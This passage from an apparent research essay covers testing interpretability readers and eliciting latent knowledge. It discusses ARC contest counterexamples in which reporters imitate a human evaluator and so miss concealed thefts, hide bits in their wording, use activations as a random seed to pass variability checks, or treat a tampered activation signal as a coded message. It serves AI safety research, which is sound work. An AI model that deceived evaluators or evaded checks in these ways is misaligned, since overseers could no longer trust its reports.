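Šekrst and Geld take their preferred standard from a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and others, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first represents Texas and then uses that to reach Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation predicted this change, and the experiment could have shown it to be wrong. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first describes how Texas enters the computation. Šekrst and Geld caution that the features belong to a substitute network built to imitate Haiku, although the answer "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself.

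The Dallas test scores only the network. A joint test would also run the verbalizer on the edited activations. A verbalizer that reads the intermediate step should write about California. One that recovers "Dallas" from the activation and supplies the state from its own knowledge should still write about Texas.

Šekrst and Geld propose a less demanding check for ordinary use. The tester edits the part of a description that says what the activation does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, that part is unverified. If it does change, the tester steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the description implies. This would catch claims that have no effect when edited. It gives weaker evidence for the other claims, because the model may respond to the difference vector as it would to a sentence added to its prompt, a problem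 Šekrst and Geld raise about the reward experiment. The result would then show what the edited words do to the model, not what the original activation was doing.

### Choosing the site, the edit and the pairs

The edit has to come at or after the point where the network computes the value, as the last row of the two-bit table shows, and before the network determines its output. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes video models for whether they have seen enough evidence to answer, measures how well the model's own answer can be read at each layer. It excludes layers where the answer is already readable, because an edit there would change the output trivially. It also discards any setup in which the probe's AUC falls below 0.80 when the prompt changes.

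Canby and colleagues gave the same edited activations to separate validation probes and to BERT's final step, which makes their study a kind of joint test. As predicted, their strongest edit in the last layer, AlterRep, made the validation probe output the opposite grammatical number every time and reduced BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb from 98.6% to almost zero. But the subject's number is nearly the same thing there as the verb BERT is about to choose, so the probe could have been reading either. Editing an earlier layer would help, but AlterRep was the most reliable method only in the last three layers. In layers 1 to 9, edits that used nonlinear probes were more reliable.

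The edit must also reach everything the reader receives, so Jiang's rule that the probe and the edit must use the same activations is harder to follow when the reader receives more of them. Bazzani and Mossing extended natural language autoencoders to several layers and token positions, and an edit to only one layer would leave the old value in the others. When the target network itself is the reader and answers questions about its own state, the edit can also affect the answer directly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore compares runs that keep the edit in place during the model's report with runs that remove it before the report begins.

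Swapping is less likely than deleting to produce unusual activations. This matters more in a joint test, because an unusual activation can disrupt the reader as well as the network, and a verbalizer may respond to it with a fluent guess. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every output was still "True" or "False" and that random edits had little effect on either outcome. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* records garbled output as a result but never counts it as evidence that the model can report on its state.

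Base and source should differ in one variable where possible, so that a swap carries over only that difference. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) used 6,144 pairs of inputs that differed by a controlled change in a count the network has to keep. It divided the change in a probe's estimate by the size of the change that should have transferred, and did the same for the change in the network's output, so a ratio of 1 means complete transfer. The two ratios show whether a swap reaches the probe, the output or both. But matched inputs don't separate a conclusion from its premises. In the two-bit network, (0, 1) and (1, 1) differ only in a, but c changes too, and swapping the whole layer moves both readers. The tester still has to know which part of the activations holds c.

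### Conclusions that the network never drew

The joint test replaces one value of a variable with another, so it requires the network to have computed that variable. Suppose the two-bit network only had to output a, and its layer held a and b but not c, their XOR. Reader 2 would still give the correct XOR on all four inputs. The tester could change the values of a and b and check that Reader 2's answers changed accordingly, but there would be no c to replace, and the network's output would depend on a regardless of how Reader 2 produced its answers.

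In a large network, the tester can't easily tell whether the value is absent or the search missed it. When Li and colleagues ran a network on "My name is Mohammad Aziz", it may never have retrieved Aziz's country. A tester who searched those activations for the country and found nothing to swap would not know whether the network hadn't retrieved it or had stored it in a form that the alignment map couldn't find. The verbalizer's answer wouldn't help, because it would name a country in either case.

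## Whether a reporter could pass these tests without translating

Researchers ran the tests described so far on readers that were already trained. A developer could also use a test during training and keep only the readers that pass it. Those readers might translate the target network's activations into words, or they might pass in some other way. Researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge, who call the reader a reporter and the target network a predictor, have catalogued other ways to pass.

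### The worst-case standard

Christiano and colleagues look for counterexamples by playing a game. A builder proposes a method for training a reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which that method produces a bad one. The situation can be unlikely, but it must be consistent and physically possible. The reporter's answer must also be clearly wrong, and the predictor must plainly contain the knowledge needed to correct it. If the breaker's situation meets these conditions, the builder has to start again. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after systems outgrow human understanding, leaving no time to find a replacement.

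In the usual setup, the predictor and the human judge both reason with Bayesian networks, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator checks the predictor's variables for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator sets it to what a person who saw only the footage and the actions would believe. If a thief puts the diamond in a pack and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is in the pack, while the human simulator reports that it is in the vault.

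Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that rewarding correct answers can't rule out the human simulator. They define an honest answer to a question about a hidden variable Y as a value y for which

P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′,

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world and o is what the agent observes. An evaluation simulator instead gives the evaluator's best guess. Suppose that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every piece of code in the training set but miss a subtler fault later. An agent that predicts the engineer's labels and an agent that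 predicts whether the code works get the same reward until then. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a bad outcome is possible, not how often it happens, and it doesn't cover a method that favours some agents over others with the same score. A developer could create such a preference by looking at how the reporter uses the predictor's activations, as most proposals in the Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest tried to do. The Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The winning proposals survived the counterexamples published up to then, but the Center's account of the results gives a new counterexample for each family of winners.

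### Rewarding answers that vary with the activations

The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, even if the diamond is gone. Some contestants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's activations change.

The counterexample is a reporter that uses the activations as a random seed. It determines which situations a human would consider possible given the footage, then uses the activations to pick one at random. Suppose that a theft has occurred in one of every 100 cases with normal-looking footage, and that the judges know this rate. The direct translator and the random reporter both report that the diamond is gone in 1% of these cases. Their answers are equally hard to predict, but the random reporter's answers are unrelated to the actual thefts, so it detects only one theft in 100.

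A reporter that answers at random could pass any swapped-activation test that counts changed answers without checking them. Bauer and colleagues did something close to the contest proposal when they rewarded activation oracles for giving different answers to identical tokens from different contexts. Conflict cases expose the random reporter because the tester knows the right answers, but in the vault example nobody knows them for the thefts that matter.

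A more elaborate proposal rewards answers that help another model, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's activations. Natural language autoencoders train their verbalizer in much the same way. But a reporter can hide information in its wording. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "the pedestal has the diamond on it" mean the same, so the choice between them can carry one bit, and 20 such choices can distinguish about a million messages. Limiting the reporter to short, consistent answers makes this harder. But the footage doesn't settle some questions, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could still answer these in whatever way encodes the most information. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that the sentences are true. Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to natural language autoencoders.

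Sam Marks proposed the opposite kind of reward, for answers that change little when the situation changes little. For example, across a series of robberies, a thief might put up a fake picture in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it happens between two camera frames. The human simulator reports a theft until the picture goes up too fast to see, then suddenly reports none, while the direct translator reports a theft every time. But it is hard to decide which situations are close. If a predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" changes its activations slightly and the situation greatly, so the direct translator's answers jump too. The same doubt applies to swaps that a tester trusts because the edited activation lies near ordinary ones.

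### Penalising what the reporter depends on

The human simulator needs the predicted footage, which comes at the end of the predictor's computation, while the direct translator needs earlier results, such as the diamond's position. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising reporters that depend on downstream activations. Contestants suggested penalising the number of activations a reporter uses, or training a reconstructor on the same activations and penalising the reporter if the reconstructor can recover the footage.

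These penalties fail if predicting what the human will believe takes fewer activations than finding out what is true. The predictor might represent early on that a plan will fool the cameras, before it has computed what happens to the diamond. A reporter could use that one value to predict that the human will believe the diamond is safe, without reading the footage. An honest reporter might have to combine many values to say where the diamond actually is, so the penalty would favour the dishonest one.

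Restricting every reporter to the same small set of activations doesn't solve this. A predictor might store a list of claims about the world, in an order that depends on which fact it inferred first. The claim about the diamond could then be anywhere in the list, so an honest reporter must be able to search all of it.

The developer could instead hide activations at random and hope some of the remaining sets allow translation but not human simulation. Suppose translation needs five particular activations, ten others each hold enough to simulate the human, and the developer keeps each activation with probability one half. About 3% of the sets allow translation. Of these, all but one in 1,024 also allow human simulation, because any one of the ten is enough. Very few reporters would have to translate, and the developer wouldn't know which ones.

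A reader that can't recover the whole input might still infer its answer from a small part of it, or from a value that implies the answer. Reconstruct-then-answer and text-only baselines can miss this because they rest on a similar idea, that a reader which can't recover the input can't be inferring its answer from it. Erasure can miss it too, since a tester who erases the footage may leave the value for "the cameras will be fooled" in place.

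Other proposals compress the predictor's activations, keeping enough to answer questions but not enough to reconstruct the footage. However, the compressor could simulate the human, calculate the probability the human would give to each possible set of answers, and store the answers in the shortest code for those probabilities. This code leaves out everything that means nothing to a human, so it can be shorter than an honest summary. The Center isn't sure such a compressor is computationally feasible, and says the compression does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder.

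### Letting the reporter define the intervention

Abram Demski's proposal in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) is the closest to an interchange intervention. It requires reporters to show how the predictor's activations would look if an answer were different. The Center's account turns this into roughly the following procedure.

1. The reporter answers questions about an ordinary case, such as one in which the diamond stays on its pedestal.
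2. A person chooses a different answer to one question, for example that the diamond is gone.
3. A search finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give that answer.
4. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed activations.
5. The reporter, with no notice of the change, answers other questions about the new state. The person judges whether its answers are plausible together.

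A plain human simulator should fail because it bases its answers on the footage. The search can make it answer that the diamond is gone only by changing the footage, so the search can't produce a theft that the footage conceals.

The procedure assumes that the search can find an edit that changes one fact and its consequences. Such an edit is easier to find if each answer depends on a fixed set of activations. If the predictor doesn't store facts in fixed places, the reporter is non-local, and the smallest edit that changes its answer may not correspond to any change in the world.

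The other counterexample is a reporter that monitors one part of the activations, which the Center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If something has altered the signal, the reporter reads the alteration as a coded message ("suppose that the diamond is gone") and simulates a human who has seen the footage and accepts that supposition. Altering the signal is a smaller change than constructing a believable theft, so the search returns the altered signal. The reporter's other answers are plausible because the simulated human keeps them consistent. Demski describes much the same reporter and points out that it would look suspicious, since it reads the same part of the activations whatever the question. But a penalty for this would only lead to a reporter that spreads the message over many activations.

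Distributed alignment search has a related weakness. It also searches for whatever edit gives the desired result, so it may find a dormant pathway. Swapping values along a direction fixed in advance is safer because the replacement value comes from the network's run on another input, so the reader has no opportunity to encode a message in it. A reader trained on swapped activations could still learn to recognise them, since they combine values that never occur together in ordinary runs. Testers should therefore keep some kinds of swap out of training.

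The vault is also a difficult case for the joint test, which compares a reader's answer with the network's output after the same edit. If a screen hides the pedestal, moving the diamond shouldn't change the predicted footage, so there is no change in output to compare with the answer. A tester could find the activations that control the diamond's position in cases without a screen, where moving the diamond changes the footage, then make the same edit in cases with a screen and see whether the reporter's answer changes. This works only if the predictor represents the position the same way in both kinds of case.

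Demski raises a further difficulty with interpreting edits to activations as events in the world. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, changing the air pressure in one place has roughly the same consequences as in a real hurricane. But a predictor may also reason backwards, from effects to causes. Suppose it infers from an alarm that someone has broken in. Changing its value for the alarm then changes its value for the break-in, although switching on a real alarm doesn't cause a break-in. The algorithm that a tester compares with the network must therefore describe the order in which the network reasons, which can differ from the order of events.

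### When the reader does some of the inference

The direct translator also does some computation that the predictor hasn't done. To conclude that the diamond is "out of the country", it checks every position for the diamond and needs to know where the border is, but the predictor may have no concept of a country. If any inference by the reporter disqualified its answer, the direct translator would fail too.

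Christiano and colleagues say, roughly, that a network knows a fact if its behaviour depends on that fact and this lowers its loss, the error that training minimises. The SmartVault predictor knows about a theft in this sense because it would predict the wrong footage if it ignored the theft. A two-bit network that outputs a XOR b knows the XOR, but one that only has to output a does not know it, even though Reader 2 can compute the XOR from its activations. They don't claim that the definition covers every case of knowledge, and leave the final decision to human judgement.

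On another view, it doesn't matter where the inference happens as long as the answer is reliable. Demski starts from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that knowledge tracks the truth, so that someone who knows a thing would not believe it if it were false. Read as a claim about interventions, this has the odd result that a predictor that sees the first domino fall, and knows that nothing will interfere, doesn't know that the last one will fall, because it would still expect the last domino to fall if a miracle stopped it. Demski therefore uses correlation instead. To trust a report of X, we need only a high correlation between X and the reporter's saying X, but we have to be careful that a correlation found in training continues in use.

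Christiano and colleagues' game shows how such a correlation could fail. The builder suggests that one person operate the vault, try to fool a human observer, and then label what really happened. For example, the camera might have 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits one that the observer doesn't think of. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training should reject it. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons better than the observer and checks all 100 flaws. Perfect reasoning would take too much computation, so this reporter does the best inference it can. It is wrong only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and then the direct translator is wrong too, so training doesn't favor the direct translator. The two reporters differ only when an attack depends on something no human understands, such as a physical effect that corrupts the camera's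 memory. The predictor may represent that attack, but a reporter that reasons only from human knowledge will say that nothing happened.

This reporter no longer imitates any particular person, and *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* calls "human simulator" a misleading name because a reporter could learn to reason for itself in many other ways. The limit on this reporter's computation might help a tester. If the predictor has solved some questions that are too hard for this reporter, a direct translator would do better on them because it could use the predictor's work. The tester would need to know the right answers from another source.

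A reader might also join two facts that the network represents separately. Suppose the network represents that the guard has the vault key, and uses this to predict that a camera will show an empty key cabinet. It also represents that the guard has gone home, and uses this to predict an empty corridor. Nothing in the network combines the two facts. When an auditor asks whether the key is still in the building, the reader combines them and answers no.

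The predictor doesn't know that the key has left if we define knowledge as use, because nothing it does depends on that conclusion. But "no" is the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition, because it is the most probable answer given what the predictor believes. They assume that agents make optimal use of their models, and say they don't explore differences in mathematical or logical ability. Their definition therefore takes into account conclusions that a real network could draw but hasn't. Demski wants the reporter to tell us only what the predictor already knows, but finds it unclear how to specify a translation that adds no "extra logical knowledge".

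The appropriate definition depends on what the auditor wants to find out. If the auditor is looking for the key, the reader's answer is useful and supported by the predictor's own information. But if the auditor suspects that the AI system planned to get the key out of the building, it would be misleading to conclude that the system knew where the key was, because the answer shows that the predictor had the information but not that it drew the conclusion.

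Swaps can test part of this answer. The tester replaces the activations for who has the key with those from a case where the key is in the cabinet. If the predicted image of the cabinet changes and the reader now says the key is still in the building, the reader depends on a fact that the predictor uses. The tester can do the same for the guard's whereabouts. Swaps can't test the conclusion itself, because the network has no value for it. But a reader could report the two facts separately and leave the auditor to combine them, so the inference is open to inspection.

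Li and colleagues' verbalizer guessed Mohammad Aziz's country from his name and so added a fact about the world that the network didn't hold. The reader in the key example adds only a step of logic. This distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since the direct translator needs some geography to say "out of the country", but it separates the two cases better than a rule against all inference by the reader.

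### Counterexamples on paper and readers in practice

The contest's counterexamples describe readers that could exist, and a proposal could be disqualified without anyone training one. Many depend on the assumption that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's activations. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect this to hold in small test problems. In one of these, a robot pushes rocks around a grid that contains two cameras and a diamond on a pressure plate, and after 200 steps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. A model predicts what the cameras and the plate will register. The Center sees very little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn here. It predicts, without experimental results, that simply training a classifier to distinguish real safety from faked readings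 should work.

Mallen and colleagues' results are also encouraging, since their probes mostly followed the correct answer when the model's output differed from it. But those probes were linear, so they had little capacity to simulate anything. The worst-case argument concerns reporters powerful enough to do so.

Verbalizers do have that capacity, but their observed failures are simpler than the hypothetical ones. Li and colleagues' verbalizer guessed stereotyped countries without any pressure to deceive a tester. The oracles that learned not to report a secret word had not learned to simulate a human observer. Jakkli and colleagues found oracles that mostly failed to react to differences between activations, whereas an oracle using activations as a random seed would react to those differences.

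The parasite feature is the closest thing in trained systems to a marked state. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sums and showed that gradient descent can find an edit that passes an intervention test without changing the variable in question. But these maps only edited the network, and no reporter learned to recognise the edits. The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps goes further, but like the counterexamples from the contest, it is an existence proof.

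One contest strategy was to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, in the hope that a reporter that is honest about a simple predictor needs only small updates to stay honest. Karvonen and colleagues did something like one step of this when they trained oracles on an ordinary model and used them on fine-tuned copies. The Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a new way of predicting the world alongside the old one. Adding a human simulator for the new part may be easier than learning to translate it, and the reporter would then be honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge. Fine-tuning a model on a secret word probably doesn't change how it represents the world much, so success on such copies is weak evidence about larger changes.

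The Center has since turned to a method that doesn't need a reporter to answer questions. The method would explain why the predictor normally expects to see a diamond, for example because light reflects off an object that stays put, and then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. If the thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, the footage looks the same but the explanation no longer holds. The Center says it doesn't yet have an adequate notion of explanation. It suggests trying the idea on language models, for instance when a model answers "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. The model may believe one statement or the other, and a working method should tell these cases apart.

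Experimenters could also use the grid with the diamond to test reporters. They can see the whole grid, so concealed thefts become conflict cases with known answers. They could train a reporter only on cases where a person watching the cameras would be right, then ask it about thefts that would fool that person. The human simulator would miss all of these thefts, the random-seed reporter would detect them no more often than chance, and the direct translator would report each theft that the predictor represents.
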